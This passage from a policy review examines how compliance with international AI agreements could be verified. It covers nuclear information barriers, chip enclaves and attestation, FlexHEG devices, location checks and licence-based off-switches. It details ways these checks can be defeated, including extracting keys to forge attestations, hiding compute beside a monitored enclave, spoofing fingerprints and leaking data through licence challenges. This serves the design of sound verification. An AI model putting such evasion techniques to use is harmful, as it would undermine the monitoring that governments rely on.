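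That figure is the chance that two rigged copies are the two that survive. It applies to a fraud that needs both instruments to give the same false answer. An inspector who wants to steal secrets may need only one rigged copy, which has a 20 per cent chance of surviving if there are ten copies (2/*n*). Comparing the two survivors would not expose the rigged copy if it gave correct readings while it leaked. There would still be an 80 per cent chance that the host dissects it, which should deter a state that fears exposure, provided the host can recognise the tampering.

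Modern chips make that last condition hard to meet. They contain millions or billions of transistors too small for ordinary X-ray imaging to resolve, and more powerful microscopes might still miss some hidden changes. Researchers at Princeton University first built an information barrier on a modern circuit board with a proprietary processor design. Kütt and Glaser's second device instead runs on an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors.

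They give two reasons for using a chip as old as the 6502. It is so limited that hiding an extra function in it would be extremely difficult, and nobody in the 1970s would have planted a flaw for use against an inspection system that did not yet exist. The 6502 is also very well understood. Hobbyists have photographed it, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors.

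The old computer was good enough. In two to three minutes it collected about 262,000 gamma rays, and its program took up only around 4,000 bytes. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times, then repeated the measurements with a weak caesium source added, and the χ² values of the two groups did not overlap. They tested laboratory sources in a simple arrangement, not warheads. The circuit cards that connected the detector to the computer were also new, and a factory still makes the 6502 today, so an inspector would need proof that a particular chip is old. Kütt and Glaser suggest checking its age or comparing it with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope. Glaser and his co-authors have also proposed storing the secret template on punched cards, so the host could see exactly where it is, and using public masks that reveal only agreed parts of it.

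### Measuring without recording the secret

Some physicists doubt that any electronic barrier can earn enough trust. Cankaya quotes "one review" as stating that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. His link leads to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), which proposes a way to protect the measurement without electronics or software and is not a review of the field. The lack of a proof is a reason to try that approach. If the quotation does come from this paper, it supports a narrower point than Cankaya's wording suggests. Nobody can show that a device is clean, but that does not mean every device is compromised.

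Many specialists share this judgement. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), a study of another non-electronic safeguard, says that the absence of hidden functions "may never be satisfactorily proven". Vavrek and colleagues, who work on testing electronic instruments, also call authentication an open problem.

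The alternative borrows an idea from mathematics called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates a version that uses neutrons and detectors with no electronics. The detectors hold tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them.

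Suppose the host knows that a genuine warhead would produce 300 bubbles in one detector. Before the inspection, it secretly loads that detector with 700 and prepares the others in the same way, so that each ends up at 1,000. A genuine warhead then gives 1,000 everywhere, apart from random variation. The inspector knows to expect this result, so it reveals nothing about the design. A dummy that let more neutrons through might give 1,100 in some places. To stop the host from preparing detectors that suit a dummy, the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test. The experiment confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The protection depends on careful handling, because a genuine warhead in the wrong position would produce an uneven pattern that reveals information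 about its design.

Kemp and colleagues use a different physical effect. Atomic nuclei absorb gamma rays at energies specific to each isotope, so the measurement can reveal a substitute material even if it looks right from outside. To hide the design, the host puts a foil of secret composition in the beam with the object. The inspector sees only their combined effect, just as someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 5 cannot tell what either one is. If the reference warhead and the object give the same result with the same foil, they match. The inspector does learn an upper limit on how much of each isotope the object contains, since that amount cannot exceed the total in the object and foil. MIT News reported that the team tested its idea on a simulated Soviet warhead.

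A related method uses neutrons. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, simulated it and found that it detected dummy warheads without revealing the design of real ones. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, then showed in the laboratory that it was feasible. But the neutron systems recorded their data digitally, so someone would have had to vouch for the recorder.

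Kowitt and colleagues removed the digital recorder. Their circuit has about 500 large, common components, such as resistors and single transistors, which an inspector can X-ray or cut open. Raw detector signals pass through only 15 of them. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so arrival time indicates energy. The circuit counts neutrons in only two time windows. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons in the first window, and neither of the two uranium isotopes in the test strongly absorbs neutrons in the second. The inspector reads the two counts from a row of lights and calculates their ratio.

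A trial at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States used a uranium foil as the mask. Highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372, and depleted uranium, standing in for a dummy, gave 0.482. The difference was about six times the statistical uncertainty, so it was almost certainly not chance. But the test was easy, because the targets were flat pieces of metal at opposite extremes of enrichment. The team has not yet tried this apparatus on plutonium or on dummies with the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron source was unstable on some days, and the published result comes from two days when it was stable. Kowitt and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could swap a component during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not worked out how to check the detector, cables and power supply.

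In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) addressed part of that gap by demonstrating a proof of concept for a passive neutron sensor. The sensor's material is meant to produce trustworthy data without secret keys or trusted electronics.

### What reached a treaty

Of all this equipment, only the simple neutron counters were used under New START. The United States has used a predecessor of TRIS at Pantex, an American weapons plant, since 1994, but only to confirm the identity of its own stored plutonium parts. The British and Norwegian barriers got no further than a joint exercise with substitute material. The Apple computer, the bubble detectors and the resonance methods are still at the laboratory stage. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to verifiably confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under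 an agreement with another party.

The United States and Russia never signed a treaty that required warhead measurements, so nobody had to decide whether a fairly good information barrier was good enough. It would therefore be too harsh to conclude that the engineers failed. But arms control has no finished product for an AI agreement to adopt, and even the best prototypes have not been tested against a rival intelligence service trying to steal a real secret.

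### What carries over to AI

Cankaya cites the nuclear record to argue that each state should have its own processors. He wants mutual inspection only for simple analogue parts, such as the glass splitters that divide a light signal between two fibres. This seems the right lesson, because the nuclear projects came closest to success when the shared part was small enough to examine completely.

Random selection also carries over to AI verification, at least for cheap parts. Destroying eight out of ten glass splitters to check the other two costs very little, but doing the same with AI servers would be absurdly expensive.

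Shrinking the whole instrument would not work for AI verification. TRIS compares 16 numbers, while an AI audit has to rerun large models, and Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. No 1970s processor could do this. The rules are also less fixed. States can negotiate a limit for χ² and keep it for years, but a ban on using AI for, say, covert influence campaigns needs software that interprets text, and that software will need updates. Kowitt and colleagues had to accept that their analogue circuit must be physically altered to change what it measures. An AI verification system should be easier to change, so its complicated part has to stay programmable and rely on other protections. Cankaya's include isolation, duplicate processors and perhaps, one day, zero-knowledge proofs of AI computations.

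AI is an easier case than warheads in two respects. First, warheads vary and radiation is random, so a warhead check needs a statistical test with some margin for error. Comparing hashes is enough to show whether two copies of a model are identical, though the verifier still has to establish that the approved copy is the one running. Second, model weights are far too large to leak through the kind of channel that Simmons found. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, which would take about 250,000 years to leak at one bit per second. Small secrets could still leak, since ten bits are enough to identify which of 1,000 groups of servers does military work.

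A warhead needs checking once or a few times, while checks on a data centre would produce compliance reports every day for years. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that even a narrow series of these reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and hiring data. Better analysis in future could extract more from the same reports. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* proposes measuring how much an inspector learns from a check, given what the inspector already knew. An AI agreement would need a similar measure for the whole series of reports, since each one may be harmless by itself.

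Daley also doubts that engineers can settle how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a technical measurement. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspections. In AI, Daley expects a damaging cycle in which states restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access.

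Daley thinks joint testing before positions harden could slow this cycle. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, and Daley suggests they could begin unofficially. China is short of AI verification researchers but may still have people to invite. Kowitt and colleagues cite recent work on zero-knowledge warhead checks from the China Institute of Atomic Energy.

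## Verification built into AI chips

Some researchers want AI chips to supply the evidence of compliance themselves, because a chip can sign a statement of which software it is running. Cloud companies already sell this function to customers who do not want to trust them with their data. Arms-control researchers needed separate instruments because a warhead cannot record its own contents. Using the chips could spare both states much of the extra equipment, but the evidence would be reliable only if the chip could be trusted.

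### How a chip vouches for its software

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone who has a chip's private key, or can certify a new key, can sign a statement about any software without having the chip. A government that could make its manufacturer issue one false certificate could therefore present an unmonitored machine as a monitored one. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer with the keys. It also has to trust the chip's designer and the foundry that physically makes the chip, because either could add a hidden way to copy out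 the secret numbers.

When the machine starts, a small program permanently fixed in the chip runs first. It loads the next program, checks its signature and, if the signature is valid, runs it. Each program does the same for the next until the operating system is running. This process, called secure boot, blocks firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware, if it lacks a valid signature. If the firmware's author is dishonest or loses control of the signing key, the chip will still accept harmful firmware.

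During start-up, the chip also hashes each program before running it and adds the result to a record called the measurement. The verifier can use the measurement to confirm that a program is the expected one. To know what the program does, the verifier also needs the source code and a build process that gives everyone who repeats it an identical program with an identical hash. Even then, the measurement may leave out settings that could change what the software does, a risk that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed in an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, cited by Gloria Z.

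The measured software then runs in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The chip creates a temporary key for the enclave and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave stores in the separate memory chips. Newer enclaves hold a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so customers can move existing software into one without rewriting it. Intel and AMD sell processors that support these confidential virtual machines, and Nvidia has extended the protection to its AI chips. A design mistake in the isolation may let the owner read or alter what is inside.

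Finally, the verifier sends the machine a fresh random number and asks for an attestation. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement, the firmware versions and the random number. Including the random number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement. Onni Aarne, a researcher on AI hardware, explains in the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that part of this is routine, since processors, AI chips and network chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates.

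*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model with unpublished weights, on confidential safety questions from the industry body MLCommons. To keep each organisation's secrets from the other, the test ran inside an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip, and only overall scores came out. The paper puts the computing overhead at under 5 per cent. It also states that the method depends on the company running the computers and the chip manufacturer not colluding. In this trial Google both owned the model and ran the computers, so the questions were safe only if Google could not, or would not, break into an enclave on computers it ran.

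An attestation also covers only one enclave, not the whole machine. The owner can run something else in a second virtual machine beside the first, and neither will contain any trace of the other. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the attestations missed 1 per cent of that capacity, the hidden work would run at 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months. One draft treaty sets its strict limit on training at 10²⁴ operations. The verifier would therefore need a separate way to account for all of a chip's work, such as measuring its power use.

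### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on enclaves. Each involves attaching a device to the server's memory. WireTap obtained a signing key from an Intel server in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for blockchain researchers. The researchers then used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network and received a secret meant only for trusted machines.

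WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the current type, so it affects the latest confidential virtual machines from Intel and AMD, as SecurityWeek reported. The equipment again cost under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) quoted the researchers as saying that some of the keys they extracted came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Nvidia's protection for AI chips relies partly on the processor beside them, so with a stolen key the researchers could run AI work outside any enclave while the machine passed Nvidia's check. A state that did the same could give a verifier valid attestations for work that no enclave had measured.

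Intel and AMD responded with advisories, and AMD has introduced protections against some attacks on memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only a hardware change can fix. An earlier Intel design for consumer computers resisted such attacks, so enclaves are not inherently vulnerable to them. But data centres will presumably keep using the affected processors for years.

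Some attacks do not require anyone to touch the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone. Trask and colleagues describe a safeguard that should stop a machine from passing off old, faulty firmware as new, because the key that signs an attestation depends on the firmware version. Someone who has the root secret can probably calculate the right key for any version, which would defeat the safeguard.

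Enclaves can leak information even when their encryption works as intended. The software that manages a server can see which regions of memory an enclave uses and when, and can sometimes infer what the enclave is working on. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) built a tool to measure this leakage on AMD processors and found it in all three existing privacy applications they tested. In the worst case, code planted inside the enclave passed data to the managing software at a rate of at least 497,000 bits per second. At 497,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would leak in about six months.

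Operators would not necessarily lose their models this way. The leak requires someone to control the managing software and also get code into the enclave, and an operator running its own model in its own building has no need to steal the weights. The verifier would be more exposed, because its confidential test questions or screening methods could leak to the operator. Weights would be at risk if one state let a rival host its model.

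Intel, AMD and Arm exclude leakage through memory-access patterns and shared caches from the protections they promise for their confidential virtual machines, and leave application developers to prevent it. Zhang and colleagues found that fairly modest changes to an application could reduce the leakage, and the maintainers of all three projects acknowledged the problem. Developers can make such changes to a small, fixed program, but it would be much harder with audit software that has to handle many models and changing rules.

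### When the machine's owner is a suspect

*TEE Anchor* notes that the physical attacks require someone to install a device on the machine, so computers in a tightly guarded data centre are safer. This is reasonable advice for cloud customers, who mainly fear a dishonest employee or another customer. The cloud company has locks, cameras and a reputation to protect.

Under a treaty, the state being verified controls the physical security of its own chips. The operator can take a server out of its rack and spend months attacking it. Gloria Z considers it relatively easy for a state in this position to extract keys by physical means. The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop admitting unknown parties as trusted members, but this does not help when the machine's known owner is the rival state.

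A treaty also undermines the assumption that the operator and the manufacturer will not collude. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, so a Chinese verifier relying on their attestations from an American data centre would have to trust them to refuse a secret order from their own government. The United States would have the same difficulty with Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre. Cankaya doubts that either side would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone their own.

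Several months before TEE.fail, Petrie and Aarne (2025) observed in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Nvidia did not claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering, so the vendors have not necessarily misled anyone. They thought that enclaves might be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. They saw enclaves as a stopgap for verification between states while engineers develop better hardware, and wanted to combine them with seals, extra sensors and intelligence work.

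### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that rival states would ideally let a trusted third party inspect their AI work and report only whether it complied. Since no such party exists, they want to build a device to take its place, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of FlexHEGs.

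A FlexHEG puts an AI chip and a small second chip, the guarantee processor, inside a sealed enclosure. All data going into or out of the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor or a buffer that it can read. It can therefore check the work without relying on data the AI chip reports about itself, and then sign a narrow claim, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train. The exact amount and the model can stay inside the enclosure. Many devices could combine their records to support a claim about a training run spread across thousands of chips.

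The guarantee processor can be much smaller than the chip that it monitors because it can repeat a sample of the work. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 similar processing units. A guarantee processor with about 1/192 of its computing power could recheck everything that one unit does, and the operator would not know in advance which unit it had chosen. (Petrie and Aarne give the fraction. The unpredictable choice is the natural way to use it.)

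The enclosure protects both chips from physical tampering. If its sensors detect an intrusion, it erases the keys so the device can no longer sign claims. It can also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues want this mechanism to be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely. A state might still worry that an accident, or a saboteur with access to the building, could destroy expensive chips.

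Petrie and Aarne think some agreements do not need the destructive version. A state that cheats in secret fears discovery, so an enclosure that shows signs of tampering may be enough to deter it. A state that openly abandons the agreement no longer cares about leaving evidence, so if the agreement is meant to bind that state too, the chip has to stop working before anyone can remove the guarantee processor.

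Such enclosures already protect small security processors that banks and others use for encryption. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. We don't know whether they would withstand an attack by a state, partly because the manufacturers keep the details secret. AI chips also give off a lot of heat, which an enclosure has to let out without leaving gaps for a probe.

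Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept a cost increase of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. Nobody has established what a FlexHEG would cost. Time may be the bigger obstacle. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the device into all leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

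Adding the device to existing chips would be quicker. One option is to replace the network card, which already handles the data passing between servers. But an added device is easier to disconnect, and someone could tamper with it or divert chips before the two are joined.

The FlexHEG proposal aimed to have the technology ready by 2027, in time for the largest planned data centres. Work on it had produced a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still listed on-chip metering among the technologies needing research and development. Ansari also noted that a FlexHEG concentrates its security in a single processor, and that no published work had addressed how much that processor would slow the AI chip. Reusing the counters already in H100 chips would be cheaper, but they were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them.

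Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of a FlexHEG is feasible, but concede that "early versions may need to compromise on security" and on how sophisticated their rules can be. These compromises would be a serious problem for an agreement between rivals, because states that reached one in a hurry would have to use an early version. They would matter less in domestic regulation, where FlexHEGs could be tried first.

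### Changes hidden in the silicon

FlexHEG proposes making the design of the guarantee processor public, so that experts from every state can search it for backdoors. Publishing it is realistic because the processor is small and contains none of the AI chip's trade secrets. Several open designs for security chips already exist, and some are in commercial products. But a state also has to know that the chip in the data centre matches the published design.

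A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Inspectors can look for one by photographing the circuits and comparing them with the design, but researchers have demonstrated a trojan that adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged. It works by altering the dopants, tiny amounts of other elements that a foundry adds to silicon to control how each transistor conducts electricity. Cankaya describes such a trojan as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. A chip that looks right may therefore behave wrongly, and every chip from the same production run could have the same fault, though altering dopants is not necessarily an easy way for a foundry to give any chip whatever behavior it wants.

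In 2026, Ilhan and colleagues surveyed methods of verifying chips during design and manufacture. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) summarises their conclusion that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. This leaves open whether several techniques together might be enough. The dangers include dopant trojans, malicious circuit blocks bought from other companies, and a different piece of silicon substituted inside the chip's package. A software update cannot repair any of these once the chip is installed.

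Petrie and Aarne propose such a combination. Inspectors would scan randomly selected chips and compare them with the open design. This should catch substituted silicon and added circuits, but it might miss a dopant trojan. The guarantee processor could also run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a regular grid of circuits that engineers configure after manufacture. A foundry would struggle to plant a trojan in the right place, because it would not know in advance what each part of the grid would do, and engineers could vary the arrangement from chip to chip.

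Their other suggestion is to use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept a result when two of them agree. A trojan in one processor then could not falsify the result by itself. Voting protects secrecy much less, because a rigged processor could leak information while giving correct results, as with the duplicate warhead instruments. The operator would have to rely on the enclosure, or on control of the outgoing cables, to stop the leak.

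### Should rivals try to trust the same chip?

Ansari argues that governments should not ask for tamper-proof hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material using seals and other measures that make tampering evident rather than impossible. Petrie and Aarne take a similar view. They acknowledge that specialists can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that a state could do this to a large share of the chips in a data centre undetected.

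Cankaya recommends that the field "strongly de-prioritizes" the search for general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states can both trust. He accepts that hardened chips are useful, such as the FPGAs with specially protected supply chains that already serve in air-defence networks. But those protect only one side, and he notes that satisfying even one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. His own design therefore keeps the two states' processors separate.

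The disagreement depends a good deal on when the tampering happens. If a fraction *f* of the chips has been altered, and inspectors recognise an alteration with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* chips is

1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

If an operator has opened 1 per cent of its enclosures and inspectors always recognise a broken one, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of exposing the operator. If inspectors recognise only one alteration in ten, the chance falls to 26 per cent, though they could raise it by inspecting more chips or coming back. Ansari's standard makes sense under these conditions. Cankaya's position is much stronger if a foundry has put the same invisible trojan into every chip. In that case *d* is close to zero, so a larger sample will not help, and seals provide no evidence of the trojan because nobody has to open the enclosure.

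Security also depends on how many chips a cheater must alter. Petrie and Aarne assume that tampering has to be widespread to be worth the risk, which is plausible if a forbidden training run needs thousands of chips and each has its own key. Theft of the manufacturer's key would remove this protection, because the thief could certify any number of fake chips. A cheater with a single chip's key could sign for machines elsewhere, but a verifier with a complete register of chips might notice more work under that chip's identity than one chip could do.

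The timing of an agreement could settle the matter in practice. A jointly trusted AI chip is unlikely to be ready within Cankaya's deadline of weeks or months. If governments had a decade and opened their foundries to each other's inspectors from the start, the research he wants to postpone would look more worthwhile. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could add a layer of defence, as long as the system does not depend on it.

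An agreement might also need the chips themselves to enforce its limits, because an external monitor such as a network tap can reveal that a state is cheating but cannot stop its chips. States that want limits to survive an open withdrawal would need a device like FlexHEG inside or attached to each chip, and both sides would have to trust it to some degree. States that are content with early warning could do without jointly trusted chips.

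In the online discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a commenter objected that even if the two states avoided shared chips, they would still need a trustworthy way to track where chips go, since the operator could build a data centre that the verifier knows nothing about. Equipment around a known data centre cannot account for chips that never arrived there, whoever made the equipment. Cankaya agreed that this problem was very important but treated it as outside his design, and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

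## Location checks, licences and off-switches

A location check helps a verifier find chips outside the declared data centres. If the check fails, the verifier has less information, but the chip keeps working. An off-switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, so it could keep a limit in force even after a state leaves the agreement.

Off-switches could also let an attacker shut down another state's chips. In the designs researchers propose, a chip needs regular licences and stops when they run out. A state that controlled the signing keys could halt another state's chips by refusing to sign new licences. A saboteur could do the same by destroying the keys or blocking the delivery of licences. If an economy or an army depended on those chips, the attacker could do great damage without entering a data centre.

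### Finding a chip by signal delay

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explained the usual location check in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply signed with its own key. The landmark times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so a reply that arrives after *t* seconds puts the chip within a distance of

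*d* = ½ × 200,000 × *t* kilometres

If a signal takes one millisecond to travel from a landmark to the chip and back, the chip is at most 100 kilometres from that landmark. This limit defines a circle around each landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

A quick reply is good evidence that something holding the chip's key is near the landmark, because the owner can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Distance, a congested network or a stalling owner could each cause a slow reply, so it is poor evidence of any one of them.

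Using rented machines, Alpay and Alpay (2026) found in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that precision depends on how close the reference points are. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, they timed signals to 30 distant reference points. The smallest resulting circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. For an Nvidia B200 chip, they used 169 public measuring stations around the world. After they discarded one physically impossible result, the other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. An older chip had fewer stations nearby, and the measurements placed it only within 270 kilometres.

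An error of 44 kilometres hardly matters when checking whether a chip exported to Malaysia is now in China, but it matters a great deal under a treaty, because the operator could hide a second data centre in the next town. To reduce the error, the verifier would need a landmark very close to each declared site, on the operator's territory. Each landmark would be another foreign device for the operator to inspect and the verifier to protect.

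### Replacing the key with a fingerprint

A location check uses timing to measure how far a reply travelled, and relies on the key alone to identify the chip that sent it. An operator that extracted the key could put it in a decoy beside the landmark and move the real chip elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) therefore proposes identifying a chip by its small manufacturing differences.

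One fingerprinting program makes a chip's many processing units race to increment a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it, which varies from chip to chip. A starting number, called the seed, determines how long each unit waits before joining, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before the chip is sold, someone runs the program with many seeds and stores the results. The verifier later sends one of these seeds that it has never used before, times the reply and compares the fingerprint with the stored one.

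Tee and Happel ran the program 480 times on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, ten times per chip with each of two seeds. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and matched a single new run to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they used the better match from two new runs, they made no mistakes. But picking the nearest of 24 known chips is easier than recognising one among millions, or rejecting an imitation that is not in the record. It is also unclear whether the fingerprints survive years of use, transport and changes in temperature.

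The program's running time may be a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the signal's journey. An operator that made the program run 1 per cent faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip 2,900 kilometres further away without delaying the reply. Tee and Happel recognise that a faster program would defeat the check. They suggest repeatedly trying to break the check and using several different fingerprinting programs, so that no single trick works against all of them.

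Registration would be slow too. A daily check with a fresh seed for five years needs 1,825 seeds, and at eight runs per seed, registering one chip would take nearly 12 hours. The verifier would then have to keep the stored fingerprints secret, because an operator that stole them could program a decoy to give the right answers.

Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, the time each processing unit takes to read from different parts of the memory. On one chip, it barely changed during six hours at full load. It also distinguished two chips without error, but they were different products, so the test provides little evidence about whether it can tell apart chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint defeats a relay, in which a nearby computer answers for a distant chip. Their experiment does not settle this, because the stations timed replies from the machine's network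 port while a separate program measured the chip. A relay could have answered the stations itself and forwarded the program to a chip elsewhere.

### What a register would be worth to an attacker

Location checks work best with a complete list of chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, which would make it harder to stockpile chips at a secret site.

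An enemy could use the same list to choose what to bomb, sabotage or infiltrate. The addresses of large data centres would reveal little, because such buildings are hard to hide. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect even undeclared ones by their heat. The register would be more useful for finding out which of several similar buildings holds the newest chips, how many chips it has and who uses them. Similarly, everyone could see the silos in the missile field that Simmons described, but which ones were occupied was secret. The address of a small or disguised site may itself be secret. Regular updates to the register could also show when a military programme was growing.

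Some attackers would rather alter the register than read it. Deleting entries would hide chips from the verifier, and changing an address could make an honest operator look like a smuggler.

Commitments could reduce both dangers. Each state could keep its own list, hand over a hash of each entry and reveal only the entries the verifier picks for inspection. Each hash would have to cover a long random number as well as the address, or an attacker could hash the address of every known data centre and look for matches. The verifier would still learn the total number of chips, which it needs to compare with the factories' output. This arrangement suits occasional inspections better than frequent delay checks, because every successful delay check reveals a chip's rough position to the landmark.

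### An off-switch in thousands of pieces

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every AI chip. Each block controls some simple task that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. It also holds a usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its task. Renewing it takes four steps:

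1. The block generates a random number, the challenge.
2. The chip's owner passes the challenge to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that challenge.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into its circuit, then raises the allowance.

The chip can stay offline, because someone can carry the challenges and licences on a storage device. Petrie's design switches the chip off when it lacks a licence, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip behind shielding. Old licences don't work because the challenge changes each time. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block renewed its licence twice a day for five years, the chance that a new challenge would match any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

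Repeating the blocks across the chip makes physical attacks much harder, because an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the tasks they control. Disrupting a circuit with a laser or a sudden change in voltage is unreliable even against one block, and a physical edit would need thousands of precise cuts on each chip. The blocks hold only a public key, so they contain no secret to extract. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100. Ansari sees a weakness in the layout, because the blocks have no single sealed boundary around them.

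Repeating the blocks does not protect against a weakness they all share. A thief who copied the authoriser's private key could license any number of chips but could not switch any off, because genuine licences would still work. Someone who destroyed every copy of the key could disable all the chips permanently. Backups of the key protect against its destruction but give a thief more places to steal it from. A flaw in the signature method would also affect every block, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip. In one design, which needs no cryptography, the licence has to repeat secret bits that the manufacturer stored in the block beforehand.

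To guard against blocked deliveries, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as emergency routes. But a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, so a saboteur who cut the power and blocked the licences at the same time could stop the chips at once. Longer licences would not prevent this, and they would give a state that had broken the agreement more time to carry on.

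The challenges could also carry stolen data. Petrie acknowledges that each renewal sends about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which may worry the owners of isolated data centres. Stolen data could be encrypted and sent in place of the random numbers, because the two look alike. If a manufacturer rigged the blocks and gave them access to the model weights, 100,000 chips renewing twice a day could send out two gigabytes daily, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in 500 days. Petrie proposes an alternative block that replaces the random number with a serial number and a counter, because random number generators are hard to verify. It would also close this leak, since the operator could predict every message.

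Petrie designed the blocks mainly to guard against a secret billion-dollar project by a non-state group, and treats defending against a government that physically holds the chips as a more ambitious goal. Like a built-in FlexHEG, the blocks would take years to reach most AI chips. He had earlier proposed a licence check in the firmware of existing chips, which would be quicker to deploy but has single points of failure that a skilled physical attacker could target.

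### Sharing the keys

Petrie proposes guarding against key theft by requiring signatures from several independent parties. This requirement also determines who can block a licence.

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Who can halt the chips by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 1 | That authority |
| Either of two rivals | 1 | Only both rivals together |
| Both rivals | 2 | Either rival |
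| Any three of five (two keys for each rival, one for a neutral party) | 3 | Either rival with the neutral party, or both rivals together |

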